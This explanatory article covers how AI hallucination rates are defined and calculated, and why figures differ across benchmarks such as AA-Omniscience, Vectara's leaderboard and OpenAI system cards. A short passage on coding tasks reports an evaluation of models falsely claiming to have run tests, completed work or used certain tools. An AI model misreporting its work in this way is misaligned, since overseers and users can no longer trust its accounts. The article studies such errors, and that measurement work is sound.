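# How to read AI hallucination rates, and why a low rate still leaves outputs to be checked

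## What a hallucination rate measures

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, sometimes presents as fact something that is false or that the document it is summarising does not support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations counted in a test, divided by a total chosen by the test's makers. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and independent firms publish their own.

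A single model can have very different hallucination rates on different tests. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 3, 2026), lists a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Six days later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported rates of 51% and 92% for the same two models on its own test, AA-Omniscience. Lower is better on both tests, and from Sol to Astra the rate fell by about two thirds on OpenAI's test and by somewhat under half on AA-Omniscience. But Astra's rate is twelve times as high on AA-Omniscience as on OpenAI's test, and Sol's is seven and a half times as high.

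Neither figure is a mistake. AA-Omniscience tests knowledge, and Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate only from the questions a model failed to get right. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. Astra's 51% therefore means that it gave a wrong answer to about half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers are false.

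OpenAI's launch post does not define the benchmark, so it is harder to tell what was counted. The post does report that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio between 12.2 and 4.2, but OpenAI does not connect the two results. The accompanying technical document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a different test, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and does not link the 4.2% to that test either. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that the launch figures changed for a time and then changed back, and quotes two Stanford researchers complaining that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation". If the 4.2% does measure how Astra describes its own abilities, someone who wants to know how often it misstates a drug dose can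 learn almost nothing from that figure.

### How a model comes to state something false

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model further to follow instructions, and many recent models work through intermediate reasoning before they answer. The basic procedure does not include comparing the finished sentence with a record of facts.

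Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in the research survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe models as learning statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. They trace hallucinations to three stages: the training text, which has gaps and biases; the training itself; and the generation of an answer, when an ambiguous request or randomness in token selection can lead to errors. In one of their examples, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote fluent but fabricated prescriptions in response to incomplete clinical prompts. Much of the difficulty is that a model produces false sentences by the same procedure as true ones, and the false ones read just as well.

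Researchers measure how often models hallucinate with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that every model attempts, along with a rule for scoring the results. The rule has to specify whether it scores responses or claims. A response is everything a model returns to one request, and it usually contains several claims, which are statements that can be checked separately. The rule also has to define what makes a claim wrong, which is harder.

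### Errors against the world and errors against a source

A factual error is a hallucination judged against the world: the statement is false. A faithfulness error is a hallucination judged against a given source: the source does not support the statement, whether or not it is true. The two often coincide, and an invented example shows how they come apart. Suppose a user gives a model this passage from a town newsletter and asks for a summary:

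> The Millgate footbridge opened in 1931. It is 84 metres long. The council closed it in March.

The newsletter contains a misprint, since the bridge really opened in 1913. The model returns four sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? | Factual error? | Faithfulness error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is 84 metres long. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It crosses the River Sorrel. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
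| It opened in 1931. | Yes | No (1913) | Yes | No |
| A flood had damaged it. | No | No (rust had) | Yes | Yes |

A tester who compares the summary with the town's records finds two factual errors, the date and the flood, while one who compares it with the newsletter finds two faithfulness errors, the river and the flood. Both would publish a rate of 50%, but the match is a coincidence, because the flood is the only error they both count. If the model had left out the sentence about the river, the first tester would have counted two errors in three sentences (67%) and the second only one (33%). A tester who counts sentences with either kind of error would find three in the original four, or 75%.

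Which count matters depends on the job. An archivist who wants an exact summary of the newsletter needs the misprint kept and may object to the added river. A guidebook writer can accept the river but would end up printing the wrong date. The example also shows a limit of every summarisation test, since a model could score 0% for faithfulness errors while repeating every mistake in its source documents.

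### Why researchers lack one definition

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, write that the field has not settled on an operational definition of hallucination, one precise enough for a tester to know what to count. The word's history explains much of this. They trace it to a 2017 paper on turning data into prose, and then to 2020 work on summarisation. Both tasks start from a source, so it made sense to define a hallucination as text that departs from that source. When people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, researchers had to decide what should take the source's place.

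One possible standard for judging an output is whether it matches real-world facts. Two frequently cited surveys from 2023, one by Huang and others and one by Zhang and others, widened the definition of hallucination to include conflict with those facts. Huang's division into factuality and faithfulness is close to the one in the footbridge example. Lamba and colleagues use a still broader definition, which includes content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable basis.

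Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark built largely at Meta, object to this widening. They put the model's training data in the source's place. On their account a hallucination is output inconsistent either with what the model learned from or with what the user supplied, and whether the output is true is a separate matter that they call factuality. They then divide hallucinations in two:

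- An *intrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the input. The river and the flood in the footbridge summary would both qualify, since the newsletter contains neither.
- An *extrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it. It typically arises when a model fills a gap in its knowledge with something invented.

The wrong date in the footbridge summary falls outside both categories. The model accurately reported what it was given, so Bang and colleagues would count the error as a problem of factuality. They illustrate the difference between factuality and hallucination with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. If a model whose training text ended in 2023 were asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Games took place, it would presumably name Tokyo, which had been correct until Paris held the Games that summer.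 The answer is false, but it agrees with everything the model learned, so it is not a hallucination under the HalluLens definition. A popular misconception that the model picked up from human writing is not a hallucination either. For that reason, Bang and colleagues classify TruthfulQA, which many developers have used to measure hallucination, as mainly a test of factuality.

Their best argument for separating the two problems is that they need different fixes. A developer can reduce hallucinations by training a model to decline when it is uncertain, but adding to what the model knows takes something else, such as supplying up-to-date documents. They also point out that facts change and people sometimes dispute them, whereas the training data are fixed for a given model.

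Outsiders can seldom read a commercial model's training data, so Bang and colleagues work around this. For one task, they generate 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia, and count every wrong answer as a hallucination. For another, they make up names by recombining real ones, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", and ask the model to describe the thing named. No training text can describe it, so any description counts as a hallucination. Both tests are sensible, but the Wikipedia task is scored by comparing answers with a reference, exactly as in a factuality test, and differs from one mainly in its choice of questions.

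Norman and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if the model makes it without a hedge and a person with the relevant expertise judges it incoherent, false or unverified. A false statement with a suitable hedge apparently doesn't count. "Unverified" covers a statement with no citation, or with one too weak to settle the point, so a correct answer about who may vote in California is a hallucination if it cites nothing. Read literally, this definition would make all four sentences about the footbridge hallucinations, since none cites anything.

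So the same summary contains two, three or four hallucinations, depending on the definition. The HalluLens scheme helps a developer decide what to fix. It is less useful to a user, because someone who books a hotel based on an outdated answer is no better off for knowing that the answer matched the model's training data. The definition from Norman and colleagues overcounts by including sentences that are true, although it does reflect the work that an uncited claim leaves for the reader. Someone deciding whether to rely on an output mostly needs to know whether its statements are true and, if the model had a source to follow, whether it followed it. Counting factual errors and faithfulness errors provides that information, as long as nobody adds the two together without saying so.

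### What else goes into the number

Testers who agree on a definition can still get different rates from the same model if one test gives it documents and another doesn't. In a closed-book test, such as AA-Omniscience, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents or search. Many products instead use retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval is meant to provide grounding, which means tying an answer to identifiable sources. A retrieved page can fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but it can also contain a misprint.

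Models also differ in how often they abstain, either by declining to answer or by admitting that they do not know. On the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of the thirteen models that Bang and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier. It gave wrong answers to 27% of the questions it attempted, compared with 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Llama abstained on 57% of the questions and GPT-4o on only 4%, so GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly, compared with Llama's 32%. Which model is more reliable depends on how much a missing answer matters to the person asking.

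A grader also has to read the answers and decide which ones contain a hallucination. The grader may be a person, a small program trained for the purpose, or another language model. Bang and colleagues used a smaller Llama model for the Wikipedia questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on the older of the two models above, describes a language model with web access that looks for factual errors. The company uses its findings to report both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. A grader that misses errors makes the tested model look better than it is, and one that flags correct claims as errors makes it look worse.

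Before acting on a hallucination rate such as 4.2% or 51%, readers need to know what they can infer from it about their own use, with their own subject, documents and version of the model. If the rate is low, they also need to know what they can leave unchecked. Some people argue that a person must check every output, because any rate above zero means that some outputs are wrong and nobody can tell in advance which ones. That argument relies on unstated assumptions about what an average implies for a single answer, how much harm an error does and, especially, how well people check.

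## What is counted and what it is divided by

Dividing by a different total can change a hallucination rate as much as choosing a different model. The 51% for GPT-6 Astra is a good first example because Artificial Analysis publishes its formula and enough other results for a reader to calculate the number of right and wrong answers.

### The AA-Omniscience formula

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the firm used an automated agent to write 6,000 test questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The agent then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or that depended on the wording of one document. For instance, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Each question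 has a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and is meant to be too hard for anyone but an expert. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions.

The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model then sorts each answer into one of four grades. One question asks how much energy a short ton of coal coke releases when burned, in millions of British thermal units and to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and Jackson and colleagues use the question to illustrate the grades:

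- *Correct*: "24.8".
- *Partially correct*: "25", which is accurate but less precise than the question required.
- *Incorrect*: "28.0".
- *Not attempted*: the model says it isn't certain of the value without checking a source.

Artificial Analysis calculates three results from these grades:

- Accuracy = correct / (correct + partial + incorrect + not attempted)
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
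- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / (correct + partial + incorrect + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the denominator shrinks as the model's knowledge grows. A vague answer such as "25" is included in the denominator but isn't counted as a hallucination, so it lowers the rate just as an abstention does.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model must answer about 12% incorrectly. Dividing that 12% by the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. The published accuracy and net score are rounded, so the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%. Artificial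 Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable in accuracy and has a similar hallucination rate, 59%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is at the other end of the scale, with a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 48%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Subtracting the net score from the accuracy again, we find that it answered about 2% of questions wrong. The table compares the two models with an imaginary one that declines every question.

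| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 48 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial or not attempted | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% | 0% |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 13% | 4% | No answers |
| Net score | 67 | 46 | 0 |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Argon's rate is much lower than Fable's. Someone about to ask a question may care more about how often they will get a false answer, which on this test is 12 times in 100 with Fable and twice in 100 with Argon. Someone who already has an answer needs to know what share of the answers given are wrong, which is about 13% for Fable and 4% for Argon. Fable's 57% hallucination rate and this 13% are based on the same 12 wrong answers, divided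 by different totals. Anyone who needs the information will find that Argon fails to give a full answer about half the time.

### What abstention does to a rate

A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their net score handles this case badly. When they launched the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models they tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth with a score of zero. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%, so a model that always abstained would still receive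 the full 5%.

A milder version of the problem affected a real model, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. It had the lowest hallucination rate (26%) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article announcing the test, but it got only 16% of the questions right. Since 26% of the remaining 84% is about 22%, it gave more wrong answers than right ones. The larger Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% and an accuracy of 36%, so it got about 31% of the questions wrong. A buyer who went by the hallucination rate would have picked Haiku, even though about 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with 46% for Opus, leaving partial answers aside.

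The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of the 60 it didn't get right, or 20%. Its developer then trains it to answer correctly 39 of the questions it used to decline. The model now gets 79 right, still gets 12 wrong and declines 9, the same figures as in Fable's row. Its rate is now 12 out of 21, or 57%.

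The net score avoids this problem, since learning 39 answers would raise it by 39 points. But it assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good. Jackson and colleagues took the idea from an earlier scoring scheme that leaves the size of the penalty open, and they set the penalty at one, which affects which model scores higher. In September, on the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon at 42 and GPT-6 Astra at 43, although Argon had answered 50% of the questions correctly and Astra 63%. Astra's additional wrong answers had roughly cancelled out its additional right ones. With a penalty of two, Argon would have led by about ten points.

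In the current figures, Fable gets 31 more questions right than Argon in every 100 and about 10 more wrong. By the same calculation, Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for a pub quiz but not for a question about drug interactions.

Other tests use other totals. OpenAI used a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, without web access, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The small model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, got 24% right and had a rate of 75%. These rates appear to be shares of all the questions, because accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 99% for o4-mini and to 100% for the larger o3. If so, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions and o4-mini declined hardly any. The same answers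 can then give three different rates:

| Wrong answers divided by | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions (as OpenAI apparently did) | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted (as in HalluLens) | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly (as in AA-Omniscience) | 33% | 99% |

Almost all of the newer model's advantage over o4-mini comes from declining to answer. On the first and third totals it looks about three times as good. When it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, which was better than o4-mini, but by much less than a factor of three.

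Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by how faithfully they summarise articles. It divides the number of summaries containing a hallucination by the number of summaries the model produced. Vectara leaves refusals out of this total, whereas AA-Omniscience includes abstentions in its total, which lowers the rate.

A model can still get a lower rate by refusing hard articles. For example, a model that refuses the 20 hardest of 100 articles and makes errors in 8 of the other 80 summaries has a rate of 10%. If it had summarised the hard ones too and made errors in half of them, its rate would have been 18%. Vectara warns of this, and publishes an "answer rate" next to the hallucination rate to show how many articles each model summarised. Its chart of the leading models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles, which limits how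 much a model can gain by refusing.

### From claims to responses

Vectara's method marks each summary as either hallucinated or not, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with ten. Counted this way, the footbridge summary has a faithfulness error rate of 100%, compared with 50% when each sentence counts as one claim.

A rate per claim is more detailed, but it depends on how the grader divides the text. For some of the tests in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had o3 list all the factual claims in a response that were relevant to the request, then check them in batches of ten. A grader that splits "the bridge opened in 1931 and is 84 metres long" into two claims will count more claims than one that treats it as a single claim. Padding also changes the total. If one of a response's ten claims is wrong, adding ten obviously true claims halves the rate per claim without correcting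 the error.

People usually read a whole response, so they may want to convert a rate per claim into the chance that the response contains an error. Call the probability that any one claim is wrong *p*. The probability that the claim is right is then 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all *n* claims in a response are right is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one error is whatever remains:

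1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A low error rate per claim can still mean a substantial chance of an error somewhere in a document. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 claims are all right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one error. With 100 claims, about the number in a long report, the chance of at least one error is 63%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors in a response often depend on each other. If a model confuses two engineers with the same surname, it will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the dates wrong together. Suppose 100 responses contain 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are wrong, a rate of 1% per claim. The share of responses with an error is 20% if each error falls in a different response, but only 1% if they all fall in the same one. Every other arrangement gives a share between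 those limits, and the 18% from the formula is close to the upper one. When errors cluster, more responses are free of errors than the formula predicts, and the responses that do have errors contain more of them.

An OpenAI chart from August 2025 allows a rough check of the formula against real use. The models are now old, but the chart is unusual in giving rates per claim and per response for the same conversations. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web and used a language model as the grader. The chart also shows that gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response. Since 4.5% of its claims were wrong, it made about 7.5 claims per response altogether. With an error rate of 4.5% and 7.5 claims per response, the formula predicts an error in 29% of responses. The table repeats the calculation for the other three models.

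| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, predicted by the formula | Responses with a major error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The predictions are between three and six times the measured figures. Most of the difference probably arises because OpenAI counted different errors for each rate. Its rate per claim counts both minor and major errors, while its rate per response counts only responses with at least one major error. A response with three minor errors and no major ones adds three to the first count and nothing to the second.

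Clustering must account for some of the gap too, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. In 100 responses, gpt-5-thinking made about 34 incorrect claims, and about five responses had a major error. If all 34 claims were major errors, those five responses would have about seven errors each, while the average response had only 7.5 claims in total. That is possible, because some responses are much longer than average, but it is much more likely that most of the errors were minor. Variation in length also makes the formula predict too many responses with errors when it is applied to an average. The chart doesn't show how many responses had an error of any size, so a reader cannot tell how much each cause contributes.

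This also means that the two figures for gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% and 4.8%, are close only by coincidence. They don't show that a whole response is about as safe as a single claim, because one figure counts all errors and the other counts only major ones. The choice of measure also affects how large the same improvement appears. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by 65%, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%.

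### How serious the errors are

OpenAI roughly accounted for severity by separating major errors from minor ones. In a plain rate, every error counts the same, so a wrong middle initial adds as much as a wrong dose. On AA-Omniscience, an answer of "28.0" to the coal coke question, which is 13% too high, counts as one incorrect answer, and so would "248", which is ten times the correct value.

Suppose a clinic tests two models on patient letters, and each makes four errors in 100 claims, a hallucination rate of 4%. One model gets four middle initials wrong. The other gets three initials wrong and states one dose at ten times the correct amount. If the clinic scores the severity of a wrong initial as 1 and the wrong dose as 100, the first model's errors total 4 and the second's total 103. Those weights are the clinic's judgment, and other users would choose differently. A genealogist, for example,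 could lose weeks to a wrong initial that led to the wrong ancestor.

A tester can also set a threshold instead of assigning weights. Artificial Analysis does this in Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which models produce legal documents for 120 tasks. Judges check each document against a list of criteria and the task's source documents. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a "material" hallucination. This rule is sensible for legal work, where a single invented clause could ruin an otherwise good contract, but somebody has to decide which errors are material. The rule also gives a contract with one material hallucination the same zero as a contract with ten.

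## How the test task and its examples set the rate

Suppose a solicitor reads that a model has a hallucination rate of 3%, measured on summaries of news articles, and starts using it to summarise leases. She could find errors in 10% of her summaries even if she counts them the way the testers did, because leases are longer than news articles and their clauses modify one another. This is a task mismatch, a difference between the task a model was tested on and the task a user gives it.

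A benchmark might have the model summarise a document or recall a single fact, while the user wants a long answer, a conversation or some code. The subject, the length of the material and the difficulty of the examples may differ too. Questions picked for being hard will also give a different rate from a random sample of what people ask.

### Vectara's summarisation test

Vectara's leaderboard shows how much the examples matter, because in November 2025 the company replaced its articles and kept the rest of the procedure nearly the same. The procedure has three steps:

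1. Vectara gives the model an article and a fixed prompt that asks for a concise, factual summary. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, to infer nothing, and to keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length.
2. A classifier called HHEM, which Vectara built, scores the summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.
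3. The share of such summaries is the model's hallucination rate.

The prompt is one source of mismatch. Someone who just types "summarise this" hasn't told the model to leave out its own knowledge, so the model may be more likely to add a true but unsupported detail, like the river in the footbridge example.

Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the post that introduced the method, argues that a model's accuracy at summarising also gives an estimate of how accurate a chatbot with web search will be when its search results are accurate. Such a chatbot has to read the pages it finds and condense them into an answer. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because the leaderboard gives the model one article at a time, while a chatbot often has to combine several pages that disagree and notice when none of them answers the question.

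The original test used about 1,000 mostly short documents, including news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. By August 2025 the six best models on Vectara's list had rates between 0.6% and 1.1%, and their summaries averaged 62 to 87 words. On a set of that size, only four or five bad summaries separated first place from sixth. Vectara cited this clustering at the top as a reason for replacing the documents.

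The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. They cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance, sport and technology, and Vectara classed about half of them as highly complex. Its example of a simple text is a journalist's account of her panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a passage from a technical manual on how a chip's pin settings determine the order in which the chip tries different ways of starting up.

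The rates rose sharply. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 3.3%, which was about five times the lowest rate on the old articles. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 all had rates above 10%. These models are about a year old now, but the results still show that a strong general model can be worse at keeping to a document than a cheap one, though Vectara doesn't explain why.

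Vectara also changed the wording of its prompt slightly, so the new articles may not account for the whole increase. Comparisons within the new set are better evidence because the prompt was the same for every article. Models had consistently higher rates on the complex articles than on the simple ones. When Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length, rates generally rose with length too.

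Part of the effect of length probably comes from Vectara scoring whole summaries rather than individual claims. Longer summaries have more claims that could be wrong, and the 20% limit allows up to about 4,800 words for the longest articles. If a model gets 0.2% of its claims wrong regardless of article length, and its errors are independent, about 2% of its 10-claim summaries will contain an error, compared with about 10% of its 50-claim summaries. Models may also make more errors per claim on long documents, but the published results don't separate the two effects.

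The new leaderboard is a closer match for the solicitor than the old one because it includes legal texts and long documents. But Vectara keeps the articles private. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but it also means she can't see whether any of the articles resemble a lease. Norman and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be open and that testers should publish their questions as well as their scores.

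### How much the type of task and the subject matter

A single model's rate can vary just as widely when it writes long answers from memory. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from 2025, compares seven models on three sets of questions. LongFact-Concepts asks for detailed answers about broad concepts, LongFact-Objects asks about specific things such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. All seven models had their lowest rate on concepts and their highest on biographies, and the highest was always more than three times the lowest. One model's rates were 2.3% on concepts, 9.6% on objects and 37.7% on biographies, a sixteenfold range.

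A likely reason is that a biography consists largely of dates, places and job titles, many of which appear in only a few documents, while thousands of textbooks and web pages explain a concept such as inflation. Someone who uses the model to write obituaries would therefore encounter hallucinations far more often than someone who uses it to explain economics.

In coding tasks, a model may call a function that doesn't exist, which the programmer will discover on running the program, or it may falsely report that it ran the tests. One evaluation in the GPT-6 Astra system card measures false reports like these, including false claims about completed work and about which tools the model could use. A summarisation test would not detect them.

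A model's results also depend on the subject, even when the form of the question stays the same. Jackson and colleagues split the AA-Omniscience results into six domains, including law, health and software engineering, and found that the top models in those domains came from three different laboratories. They recommend choosing a model for the intended use rather than for its overall score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main group of tests, which includes AA-Omniscience, is primarily in English. A question in Portuguese about Brazilian tax law would therefore differ greatly from most of the questions in AA-Omniscience.

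### When testers choose examples because they are hard

Vectara's old articles probably made hallucination look rarer than it would be in many workplaces. Testers can also choose examples that make it look more common. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It removed identifying details and had the new model respond. OpenAI then measured how often the response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged.

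This is a sensible way to check whether a new model still makes mistakes that bothered people, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes in general. OpenAI warns that it expects the rates to be much higher than in everyday use by its customers. It gives similar warnings about several other tests in the card that it built from difficult cases.

Suppose an old model and a new model each make an error in 300 of the same 10,000 conversations, a rate of 3%, and both models fail in 120 of them. If a tester gives the new model only the 300 conversations in which the old model failed, the new model makes an error in 120. Its error rate on this test is 40%, more than 13 times its rate across all 10,000 conversations.

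This kind of selection can distort comparisons between models. In the same example, if the old model is retested on its 300 failures, it might fail 70% or 80% of them again, against the new model's 40%, although the two are equally reliable overall. OpenAI recognises this effect in another part of the card, on attempts to trick models into giving dangerous help. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were to be expected because the prompts in that test were designed to defeat earlier models.

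OpenAI also reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on the flagged conversations. The card says only that the conversations came from users of "prior models". If Sol was one of them, the comparison somewhat favours Astra. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though, because Astra also did better than Sol on AA-Omniscience, whose questions did not come from complaints about OpenAI's models.

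Flagged conversations are also limited in the opposite direction, because users can flag only the errors they notice. A plausible wrong date that nobody questioned will never enter the test, though such errors may be the ones a reader most needs to know about.

AA-Omniscience is also hard by design. Jackson and colleagues tested each candidate question on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to keep the final set challenging. Questions that every model can answer do little to distinguish models, but people often ask them. A user whose questions are easier on average should expect a smaller share of wrong answers than the test produced.

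Harder questions raise the chance of getting a wrong answer much more directly than they raise the published hallucination rate, because that rate excludes correct answers. If Artificial Analysis doubled the length of the test by adding easy questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered all of them correctly, the share of questions it got wrong would fall from 12% to 6%, but its hallucination rate would stay at 57%.

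### When a figure transfers to other work

A hallucination rate gives a fair estimate of the errors in someone's own work if the tester used tasks of the same type, with similar subjects, length and difficulty, and sampled them without favouring easy or hard ones. The tester must also have counted the errors that matter to that person and divided them by a useful total. Few published rates meet all these conditions. The OpenAI chart based on representative ChatGPT prompts comes closer than most, but it describes the average across all users' conversations, and most people's use differs from that average.

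A ranking of models can hold for a new kind of document even when their hallucination rates change. If leases are harder to summarise than news articles by about the same amount for every model, the model that did best on news will also do best on leases. The evidence only partly supports the common claim, based on this reasoning, that benchmark scores are unreliable in absolute terms but still good for comparing models.

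Astra had a lower rate than Sol on AA-Omniscience and on OpenAI's launch benchmark, and it did better in two of the system card's tests of honesty about its own work. But the size of the improvement varied widely. Sol's rate was less than twice Astra's on AA-Omniscience. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was four times as high for false reports during coding, and ten times as high in a test of whether the model reports that its search tool isn't working. A buyer could reasonably have inferred from any of these tests that Astra was the better model, but not that it would make a quarter as many errors in the buyer's own work.

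Rankings of many models are less stable. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares the hallucination rankings of 20 models on an existing leaderboard and on a newly generated test. The top four kept their places, but across the whole list models moved by an average of 3.5 places, and one moved by nine. Of the 190 possible pairs of models, 77.9% were in the same order on both tests. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so the old ranking was informative, but someone using it to choose between two of these models would have picked the one that ranked lower on the new test more than one time in five.

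Changing the articles and the grader can reverse the ranking of two models, even when the task is still to keep to a supplied text. On Vectara's old articles, OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, lower than that of a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports results from FaithJudge, which also measures faithfulness to a source but uses a language model guided by human-labelled examples as its grader. On FaithJudge, o3-mini-high's rate was 12.5%, more than 15 times its rate on Vectara's old articles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 6.7%.

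The ranking is even less likely to stay the same when the type of task changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, 6.3%, of the twelve models on the FaithJudge poster, but Jackson and colleagues use a September 2025 version of it as an example of a model that has broad knowledge but hallucinates often. The two results are compatible because a model can be good at keeping to a document but bad at declining to answer when it has no document and lacks the knowledge. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of a Google benchmark with four types of task, also shows that the order of the models changes with the type of task.

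In some tests, scores depend so much on the choice of examples that the models are hard to rank. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) describes a test called Whiteboard, which sorts what models write into ten kinds of hallucination and seven kinds of imagination. Differences between the test items accounted for 74.5% of the variation in scores, and differences between the 58 models for 0.41%. Only 3.3% of the pairs of models could be reliably told apart by their scores. Whiteboard is unusual, partly because it also scores imagination, and models differ far more on AA-Omniscience, where the current rates run from 4% to 59%. Still, anyone comparing two models on a leaderboard should look at the gap between them before their positions. A model at 4% will probably guess less often than one at 59% on other knowledge questions too, but a lead of half a percentage point may disappear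 with a different set of examples.

### Estimating a rate for one's own work

Most people use a model for more than one kind of task, so no single benchmark matches what they do. They can get a better estimate by weighting the rate for each type of task by its share of their work:

overall rate = (share of task 1 × rate on task 1) + (share of task 2 × rate on task 2) + …

Suppose 70% of the solicitor's requests are for summaries, where a model's hallucination rate is 3%, and 30% are questions it must answer from memory, where its rate is 20%. The summaries contribute 0.7 × 3% = 2.1% and the questions 0.3 × 20% = 6.0%, so she should expect an error in about 8.1% of responses. Nearly three quarters of the errors will come from the questions, although they make up less than a third of her requests. She might gain more by looking up facts elsewhere than by finding a model that writes more accurate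 summaries.

The mix can also determine which model scores better. In the table, Model A is the one just described, and Model B has a rate of 8% on summaries and 5% on questions.

| Share of requests that are summaries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| 70% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

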